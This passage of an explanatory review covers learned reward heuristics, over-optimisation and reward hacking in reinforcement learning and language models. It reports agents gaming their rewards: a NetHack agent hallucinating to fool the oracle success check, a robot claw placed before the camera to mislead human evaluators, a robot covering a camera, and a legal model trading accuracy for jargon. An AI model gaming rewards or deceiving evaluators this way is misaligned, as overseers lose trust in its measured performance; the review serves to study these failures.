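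Researchers have tried to clean up such labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which the replays and the language model agreed on where the error was. A model trained on what remained, about 40 percent of the data, found wrong steps about as well as one trained on all of the language model's judgments. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects the labels using the trained model's own confidence.

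### A judge that compares two positions

CivTelescope, a learned heuristic, is a language model with 7 billion parameters that compares descriptions of two positions and predicts which will lead to the higher final score. Each description lists every player's current score and the agent's gold, technologies, cities and units. Liu and colleagues trained their model on 10,800 pairs. Since a language model's answer can depend on which position comes first, they test it with both orders and average the answers.

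The judge was right on 77.5 percent of trap pairs from games it had not seen. Six language models without this training, including GPT-6 Astra, were right on 26 to 34 percent. They got 77 to 82 percent of the other pairs right, so they were mostly following the score. Warning the frontier models in the prompt that visible scores can mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs to only 32–38 percent.

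High accuracy on traps means little by itself, because a judge that always chose the position with the lower score would get every trap right. In Othello, GPT-5.6-sol judged 81 percent of traps correctly but only 49 percent of the other pairs. The trained Freeciv judge got 88 percent of the other pairs right. If a quarter of all pairs were traps, the trained judge would be right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the current score and 70 percent for GPT-6 Astra, an untrained judge.

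The judge's advantage comes largely from information in the position other than the score. It still ranked 69 percent of traps correctly when the score numbers were hidden, compared with 11 percent when it was given only those numbers.

Learning from comparisons also seems to have helped. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model to predict each position's final score directly, the predictor fitted its training positions well but got only 52 percent of new traps right, against 69 percent for the judge on the same pairs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the predictor had only 2,583 labelled positions to learn from. Kazemnejad and colleagues similarly found that learned value networks in mathematics barely beat chance at ranking alternative steps.

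The judge was less impressive under a different set of Freeciv rules, where it got 59 percent of traps right. GPT-6 Astra got 49 percent, but the difference between the judge and the best untrained model was within the margin of error. The direct predictor did about as well as the judge, at 62 percent.

### Outcome labels against preference labels

A designer could skip the replays and ask a strong language model which position is better, as Motif did with NetHack messages. Liu and colleagues tested this by training two judges on the same 3,592 pairs. One learned from replay outcomes and the other from the preferences of GPT-5.6-sol. On new traps, outcome labels gave 61 percent and preference labels 39 percent. GPT-5.6-sol itself got 33 percent. (The 77.5 percent above comes from the larger training set.)

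The preference-trained judge learns the labeller's errors because it is trained to agree with the labels. Suppose the labeller wrongly prefers the higher-scoring position in two traps out of three. The judge then minimizes its loss by giving that position a probability of about two thirds, unless it can tell the labeller's mistakes from its correct answers. More labels of the same kind would only make it reproduce the error more precisely. Replays also produce errors, but many of these are due to chance and can favor either position, so they tend to average out.

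The experiment used one training run per judge, and the two confidence intervals just touch, at 48 percent. Liu and colleagues also compared each judge at its best point in training. The gap was about as large (69 against 44 percent) and the intervals no longer overlapped, but choosing the best point inflates both judges' results.

### Turning preferences into a potential

The judge compares two positions, but a reward has to be a number. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a small set of reference positions from nearby turns whose final scores they already know. The judge compares the current position s with each reference r₁ to r_M, and the potential is

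Φ(s) = Q( (1/M) Σ p(s beats rⱼ) )

Here p is the judge's probability that s leads to the better outcome, and Q(w) is the score a fraction w of the way up the sorted list of reference scores. Suppose the four references finished with 7, 15, 25 and 33 points, and the judge gives s probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of beating them. The average probability is 0.6. The point 0.6 of the way up the list is four fifths of the way from the second score to the third, so Φ(s) = 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 23.

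The choice of references affects training. In one run, replacing references that scored between 7 and 33 with ones that scored between 2 and 36 turned a slight decline in the agent's training score into a slight rise. Old references become less useful as the agent improves, so the program regularly selects new candidates from recent games. It adopts them only if the resulting potential still ranks other recent games reasonably well.

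The agent learns from changes in this potential. For each decision t, training uses an *advantage*, a number that is positive if the decision turned out better than expected:

Aₜ = Σ λᵏ⁻ᵗ (Φ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)) + λᵀ⁻ᵗ (R − Φ(s_T))

The sum runs from k = t to T − 1, R is the final score, and λ is 0.9. If λ were 1, the changes would cancel and leave R − Φ(sₜ), so only the final score would distinguish one continuation from another. With λ = 0.9, a change ten decisions ahead has a weight of 0.35, while a final score 50 decisions ahead has a weight of about 0.005. Early decisions therefore depend almost entirely on the judge. Setting λ below 1 is mathematically the same trade-off that Cheng and colleagues made when they shortened the horizon, so the guarantee of policy invariance no longer applies.

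### Training results at each stage of the game

The agent is an 8-billion-parameter language model that plays against three of Freeciv's built-in players. Liu and colleagues trained it in four phases, with 20, 40, 80 and then all 120 turns left to play, each continuing from the previous one. They compared three rewards: the final score only, the current score as a dense reward, and the judge. In the last phase they added two hybrids, which start each game with one of the simpler rewards and shift to the judge around turn 35.

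The table gives the average gain in final score during each phase, over three training runs, on 45 starting positions that the agent had not trained on. The last two columns describe full games after all four phases.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | 120 turns left | Final score | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.2 | 4.2% |
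| Current score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.3 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.3 | 9.7% |
| Current score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.4 | 6.0% |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.4 | 4.0% |

In the phase that begins at turn 40, with 80 turns left, the judge gained more than both alternatives in every training run. Traps are still common then, and the judge's evaluations already distinguish between positions. In each of the other three phases, at least one simpler reward did better. Near the end of the game, the current score is already close to the final one. At the start, positions contain little for the judge to evaluate. Between turns 10 and 29, the rank correlation with the final score was only about 0.1 for the judge's potential, compared with about 0.35 for the current score. The hybrids therefore introduce the judge later. Reversing that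 order, by using the judge first and the final score afterwards, gained only 1.76 points.

The gains in the table are hard to compare because each agent started a phase from its own earlier training. The agent trained on the judge had gained less with 40 turns left than the one trained on the final score, so part of its 8.94-point gain may be catching up. In the last phase, both hybrids continued from the judge's agent. They beat the agent trained on the judge alone, which had the same starting point, in all three runs, by 2.4 points on average. Their lead over the agent trained on the current score is less certain, because it is only about 0.3 points, the starting points differed, and gains varied by several points between runs.

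Three of the five rewards led to final scores within 0.2 points of each other. The untrained model scored 7.4 and the best of five prompting methods scored 13.2, so training the agent at all made far more difference than the choice among these rewards.

The agent rewarded by the judge alone came last, mostly because it was eliminated more often, which counts as zero. Without those games, the average is about 23.6 for this agent and 24.2 for the one rewarded by final score, so eliminations account for roughly two thirds of the gap between them. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the judge's agent was eliminated more often, and the judge's accuracy on pairs of positions didn't predict it.

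### Is a more accurate heuristic a better reward?

A measure that ranks positions more accurately can still be a worse reward, as happened in Freeciv. Across the agent's full-length training games, the current score ranked positions better than the judge did at every stage. Between turns 50 and 69, its rank correlation with the final score was 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for the judge. Yet with 80 turns left, the agent trained on the judge gained more than ten times as much as the agent trained on the current score.

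One likely reason is that the correlation mixes games with different starts. A good start raises both the current and the final score, which makes the current score look informative. But the advantage uses changes in the potential during one game, so the quality of the start largely cancels out. The heuristic therefore has to detect the effect of the agent's own decisions, and the same-start pairs, which test this, had many traps. Liu and colleagues also found that the judge improved most on the current score's predictions in this phase, where it explained an additional 24 to 26 percent of the variation, compared with 2 to 11 percent in the other phases.

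Learning can also be slow with a heuristic that ranks everything correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences rates a language model's answers. The paper measures accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and *reward variance* as how much the reward model's ratings differ among the answers the language model is likely to give.

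Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often. A perfectly accurate reward model rates them 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and gives low ratings only to answers the language model never produces. The best answer is then only 0.01 above average. A less accurate reward model rates the same answers 1, −0.5 and −0.3, reversing the order of the two worse ones. The best answer is now 0.93 above average, so training pushes towards it about 90 times as hard.

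Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. The same reward model can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so no single reward model is best for every language model.

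In their main experiment, they trained a language model with each of six reward models, all adjusted to the same scale, and used a larger reward model as the true objective. One of the six ranked answers exactly as the larger model did but gave them ratings that were closer together. Training with it raised the true objective much more slowly than training with models that ranked only about two thirds of the language model's own answers correctly. After one round of training, the gain in the true objective had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because one of the six was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

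For the first couple of rounds, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true objective. With longer training, the score on the true objective levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. The reward model's accuracy therefore matters more the longer the agent trains.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors in a reward can help. In their simplest model, training raises an answer's score in the policy at a rate of

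(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward)

A policy might give an excellent answer worth 1 with a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one worth 0.8 with a probability of 0.2, and bad ones worth −1 the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.62. The policy moves towards the excellent answer at a rate of 0.016 and towards the mediocre one at 0.284, more than 17 times as fast, and it can stay at the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward instead rates the mediocre answer at −1, which an accuracy test would count as a mistake, the average drops to −0.98 and only the excellent answer gains.

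They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When the model got half credit for each constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one, whereas it learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. If the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward usually worked. Partial credit can also succeed where the all-or-nothing reward fails, so these results don't show that sparse rewards are better in general.

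Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the improvement it produced was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that their theory classed as harmless usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but often still a weak one.

Robotics provides a counterexample. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to watch a video of a robot's attempt at a task and rate its progress from 1 to 5. They then used versions from different stages of the model's training as the reward in three simulated tasks. The robot tended to do better when the ratings had a smaller average error, with a correlation of 0.83 between rating accuracy and performance.

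The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Lee and colleagues measured the size of the errors, not just the ranking, so a model whose ratings were all close together would have scored badly. They also compared versions of one model, which probably differed mainly in how well they had learned the task, while Shang and colleagues deliberately chose varied models. Accuracy is therefore probably more useful for deciding whether a heuristic has trained long enough than for choosing between different kinds of heuristic.

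## Why can training harder on a flawed heuristic lower the true result?

Over-optimisation means training on a proxy past the point where further gains in the proxy lower the true objective. This happened to the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover. Their return kept rising while their win rate fell. With some errors in the heuristic, the true result keeps improving, but by less than the heuristic predicts. The true result declines only if the errors are large enough to outweigh the true value, or if the agent can increase them by giving up something the designer wants.

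### Selection error disappoints but does no harm

Suppose a program generates plans at random, rates each one with a heuristic h and carries out the plan with the highest rating. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and h equals the true value plus independent noise from the same distribution. With 100 plans, the winner has an average rating of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. The rating is higher because the winning plan usually has positive noise as well as a high true value.

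Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the true value and the noise are both normal with mean zero, then

expected true value = h × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. It is smaller for noisier heuristics but stays positive, so a higher rating always means a higher expected true value. With 10,000 plans, the winner's rating averages 5.4 and its true value 2.7. The gap between them is larger than with 100 plans, but the program still does better.

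### Errors that swamp the true value

The result changes if the errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose h is exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000 and adds a huge error to the value of each remaining plan. Suppose also that these errors differ so much in size that the plan with the largest one always scores highest. The program does well until it examines enough plans to come across such an error. After that, it picks a plan whose true value is only average.

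| Plans examined | True value of the winner, normal noise | True value of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results of this kind for language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorems depend on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

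Designers who train a language model on human feedback usually start from a base model and try to stop the policy from moving too far away from it. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the new policy's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) is the base model's. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, limiting this distance gives little protection. Suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises this chance to 10/t increases its average reward by at least 10. With t = 1,000, the policy changes about 1 percent of its answers and has a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003, and the average reward still rises by at least 10. Nearly all the answers are unchanged, so the true value hardly differs from the base model's.

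In catastrophic Goodhart, the true value falls back to where it started, not below it. Kwa and colleagues also point out that policies with this outcome are only some of those with high reward, and that training may not find them. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value grows without bound as the designer relaxes the penalty.

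Independence is a stronger condition than it looks. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which h is right on average at every true value, but has noise with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre plans, those between −1 and 1, and no noise for the rest. About one plan in 27,000 is a mediocre one that gets a rating of 8 or more by luck. Plans that are truly worth 8 are more than ten billion times rarer. However strictly the program selects, the average true value of its choices therefore can't climb past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because mediocre plans near 1 need the least luck.)

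Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining the ratings of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The ratings were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model overrated. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1 percent of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, so a worse error may exist. But if real reward models are light-tailed, something else has to explain the measured declines. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value depend on each other, so that answers with a high error tend to be bad.

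### Why the decline starts at a boundary

Such a dependence can arise simply because an agent has a limited number of moves. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

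The expected return is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its η(s, a) values, and each reward gives the direction in which the return rises fastest.

In a small example, an endless game has one state and three actions: collecting coins, clearing the road to the exit, and waiting. With γ = 0.9, the discounted counts of the three actions always add up to 10, so the possible policies form a triangle. Its corners are "always collect", "always clear" and "always wait", and the random policy is in the middle. The proxy gives 3 for collecting, 2 for clearing and 0 for waiting, while the true objective gives 1, 3 and 0. Across the triangle, the directions in which the proxy and the true objective increase fastest are 60 degrees apart.

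| Point on the path | Collect | Clear | Wait | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Edge of the triangle | 6 | 4 | 0 | 26 | 18 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, replacing waiting with collecting and some clearing, and both returns rise. At the edge of the triangle it has no waiting left to give up, so it can increase the proxy return only by sliding along the edge towards "always collect". Each unit of clearing that it turns into collecting raises the proxy return by 1 point and lowers the true return by 2. The true return now falls because the agent has run out of changes that improve both, even though the proxy is no less accurate than it was at the start.

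A real task has far more dimensions, so the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are all deterministic policies. The path of steepest ascent hits one side after another and turns each time. A turn doesn't always lower the true result. If the true objective gave 3 for collecting and 1 for clearing, sliding along the edge would raise it. But with each turn the path points further away from the proxy's direction, so a decline becomes more likely the longer the agent trains. A decline is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true objective is smaller.

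Karwowski and colleagues then measured how often the decline occurs. They generated small tasks, including grids, a walk along a cliff and random networks of states, and gave each a random true reward. Each proxy blended the true reward with a second random one. They varied how strongly the policy was optimised by using an exact planning method with a setting that controls how random the behaviour stays. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. Agents that discounted the future more heavily tended to be less affected, and the number of states made no clear difference. The percentage is weak evidence about heuristics that people design, because those aren't random blends.

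The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ, training should end as soon as

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

In the triangle, the proxy's steepest gain is 2.16 per unit of distance, and with θ = 60°, training stops when the gain falls below 1.87. The first stretch gains 2.16, so training continues. Along the edge the gain falls to 0.71, so training stops there, with a true return of 18. The rule uses only the proxy's figures and the bound on the angle.

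In the experiments the rule prevented every decline, but it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of task, because it stops as soon as the reward under any true objective within the angle could fall. Even if the proxy in the triangle were exactly right, the rule would stop at 26 points out of a possible 30. The losses varied widely, and in the random networks half the runs lost almost nothing. The harder problem for a designer is probably finding θ, since the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the assumed one.

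### Almost every heuristic is hackable in principle

Could a designer find a proxy that never conflicts with the true objective? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost impossible. They call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. Their main theorem covers any set of policies with room to move in every direction around at least one of them (in mathematical terms, a set that contains an open set). On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

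The triangle shows why. Unless the two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step, but it holds for any game rules. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because that group still leaves room for such changes. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid it either.

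With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it can be hacked, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. The rooms' true values also matter. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the last one is worth 3, because that room alone is then worth more than the other two together.

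Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts any conflict, even one involving policies that training would never reach, so a proxy that it classes as hackable may still work well. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that better separates the harmful cases, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it formally. This definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

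With the random policy as the reference, the proxy in the triangle has a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward, and training on it takes the true return from 13.3 at the start to 10 at the end, so it counts as hackable. If the true objective gave 2 for collecting, the true return would rise from 16.7 to 24 and then fall to 20. Training would still have gone on too long, but the proxy wouldn't be hackable under this definition, because the agent would end up better than it began.

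### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest.

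With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions were correct for n up to 60,000.

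Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards and less decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues point out that simple selection error can't produce this decline, because the true value would keep rising with the proxy.

Their results on policy size were unexpected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Earlier in 2022, Pan and colleagues had found a different pattern with hand-built flawed rewards in a range of other environments. More capable agents, with larger networks, finer control over their actions or longer training, often got more proxy reward and less true reward. Sometimes the behaviour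 changed abruptly once the agent passed a certain level of ability. By Skalse and colleagues' account, the flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

These findings may be compatible. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of one kind of model, and measured them at equal distances from their starting points, but a stronger agent may move further from its starting point.

### What later work confirmed and revised

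Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

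Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

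where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second term follows from selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the program can do no better than pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of a normal sample grows very slowly with its size. With p = 1, raising M from a thousand to a million lifts the ceiling only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The formula also implies that the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that, the agent risks over-optimising.

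Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, so whether the formula holds for full reinforcement learning is still unknown.

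Not every flawed proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that scores every answer wrong by the same constant and so still ranks them all correctly. The paper also reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among answers without further training. With these methods, the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall first and recover later, depending on the conditions.

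Shang and colleagues, who showed that some reward errors help, also identified two kinds that usually have no effect. One is a wrong reward that is still below the policy's initial average reward, since training generally pushes the policy away from such answers anyway. The other is a wrong reward for an answer the policy hardly ever gives. They proved in a simplified model that this second kind barely changes the result of training. For this to hold, the answer must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

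In recent language models, the true result can start to fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger test of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer and looked more like a lawyer's work, with more citations and legal jargon.

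*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Training on those scores led the language model to keep apologising, until training collapsed.

Updating the proxy during training only partly prevents over-optimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy over-optimised a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores within 200 steps. Each update corrected the proxy, but the policy then over-optimised it again just as fast. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. It also reports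 that reward models that reason before scoring do better in validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

Exploitation can also occur while the true objective is rising. *CriticHack* (2026) studies simulated robots that learn from a model's evaluation of camera images, in tasks that require telling objects apart by colour or position. Their success rate rose during training while one specific kind of failure became more frequent. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this, even if it was measured perfectly.

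### Deeper search can also make a flawed evaluation worse

A version of this problem appeared in game programs long before anyone trained language models. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead treats a loss postponed beyond those moves as a loss avoided. The chess programmer Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in 1973. Suppose a chess program is bound to lose a trapped bishop, worth 3 points, within the moves it examines. If it gives up a pawn with check, the opponent has to respond, and the loss of the bishop is delayed until just after the last move examined. The count is then −1 instead of −3, so the program gives up the pawn. It may do the same with another pawn on the next turn, and it ends up two pawns and a bishop down, 5 points behind instead of 3.

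Searching further ahead moves the horizon away, but around 1980 Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently proved that in some games it also makes decisions worse, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

A small model shows how searching deeper with a flawed evaluation can increase errors. Each position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. The values of neighbouring positions are independent, and about 62 percent of positions are won at every depth. The evaluation misjudges one position in ten at random. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A program that searches one move ahead recognises a lost position only if it judges both of those positions correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It therefore misjudges 19 percent of lost positions, compared with 10 percent without search. Its error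 rate in won positions falls to about 7 percent, but over several moves this doesn't make up for the extra errors in lost positions. The overall error rate rises from 10 percent without search to 14 percent with two moves of search and 19 percent with four.

Real chess programs generally play better when they search deeper. Nau and Beal later traced the difference from the model mainly to its assumption that the values of neighbouring positions are independent. In most games a good position leads mostly to other good positions, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. If the two moves in the model always led to positions of equal value, two moves of search would cut the error rate from 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, because a misjudged move would usually have a correctly judged neighbour to offset it. A real search also reaches some positions where the game is over and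 the program needs no estimate.

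## What goes wrong when the heuristic reads observations and not the true state?

If a heuristic works from observations, an agent can raise its value in two ways: by improving the situation or by changing what the heuristic receives as input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the observation as

o = O(s; θ)

Here s stands for the facts that matter to the task, such as whether a room is clean. θ stands for how those facts show up in the observation, which depends on, for example, where a camera points and what is in front of it. The reward is h(O(s; θ)), and the agent's actions can affect both s and θ. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when the agent pushes θ outside the range the designer intended. Turning its head is an acceptable way for a robot to change its camera image, but taping a picture over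 the lens is tampering. Unlike the agents in the navigation study, which saw only nearby squares, the agent here may see everything. The problem is that the heuristic's input is limited to the observation.

### A cleaning robot and a camera

Suppose a room is either dirty or clean. After every move, a robot receives a reward of 1 if the image from a ceiling camera shows no dirt, and 0 otherwise. Cleaning the room takes ten moves. Covering the camera with a cloth takes one move, and the image then shows no dirt. The task never ends and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a robot that first produces a dirt-free image on move n gets a return of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − 0.9).

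| Plan | Moves needed | Return from the heuristic | Discounted time the room is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 10 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 10.0 | 0 |

The heuristic is correct in both states when nothing covers the camera, so a designer who tested it on ordinary images would find no errors. A penalty of more than 6.1 for covering the camera would make cleaning the better plan, but the designer would need some other way to detect the cloth.

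Adding the heuristic as a potential to a true reward for cleaning would also remove the problem, because covering the camera would then bring no lasting gain. This fails if the supposedly true reward also depends on an observation.

Everitt and colleagues point out that when the agent and the reward function share a sensor, such as a camera, the agent has a reason not to block it, because it would lose information it may need later. The cleaning robot doesn't have this reason if it navigates with a camera separate from the one the reward function uses.

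### Motif's oracle task

Klissarov and colleagues gave agents in one NetHack task a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress. Adding Motif's reward, which was learned from Llama 2's preferences, raised the success rate to about 30 percent, but the successful agents almost never left the first level.

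The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game. The agent then looked for another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The software that runs the task detected the apparent oracle next to the agent and marked the task complete.

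The agent had therefore fooled the task's own success check, which relied on how a character appeared. Training on the learned heuristic gave the agent the survival skills it needed to do this. The heuristic may also have encouraged some of the steps directly, since its highest-rated messages include several about killing monsters and two prompts about whether to eat a corpse.

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*: two rewards that each produce aligned behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour when combined. The description fits Motif's reward better than the task reward. With the task reward alone, the agent had no success of any kind. That reward was already flawed, but the agent could not exploit it. A more capable agent trained on the task reward alone might have found the same trick. Dharna and colleagues similarly warn that a stronger search can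 uncover exploits that earlier methods missed.

The behaviour disappeared when Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's prompt. The new prompt had nearly the same meaning, but it told the model to summarise each message instead of analysing it, and to comment on uncertainty. The agent trained with the resulting reward learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle, even though the success check had not changed and the exploit was still available. The same rewording made no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score. A designer could hardly have predicted either result from the wording, so rewording is a poor safeguard.

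A more dependable fix was to count success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Motif agents still solved the task under this rule, though less often.

### The robot claw and the animated flowers

A human evaluator can be misled in the same way. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a system learned a reward from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw the scene from a single angle and could not judge depth. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to estimate.

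An agent can also benefit from misleading observations without creating them. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent on Pokémon Red with a reward for seeing new screens. The program stored shrunken copies of past screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent quickly left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, animated flowers and people walking around kept combining into screens that counted as new.

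Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, so the animations no longer earned repeated rewards and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The threshold has to be high enough to exclude animations but low enough to recognise new places that resemble old ones. Pleines and colleagues later rewarded new map coordinates instead, which animations don't affect.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

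Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a theory of such cases. Let G be the true return of a complete run, and G_obs the return that an evaluator expects after seeing only the observations. The *overestimation error* of the run is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

The underestimation error, E⁻, is max(0, G − G_obs). If each state always produces the same observation, standard training on human comparisons leads the agent to maximise the average of G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs, instead of the true objective J.

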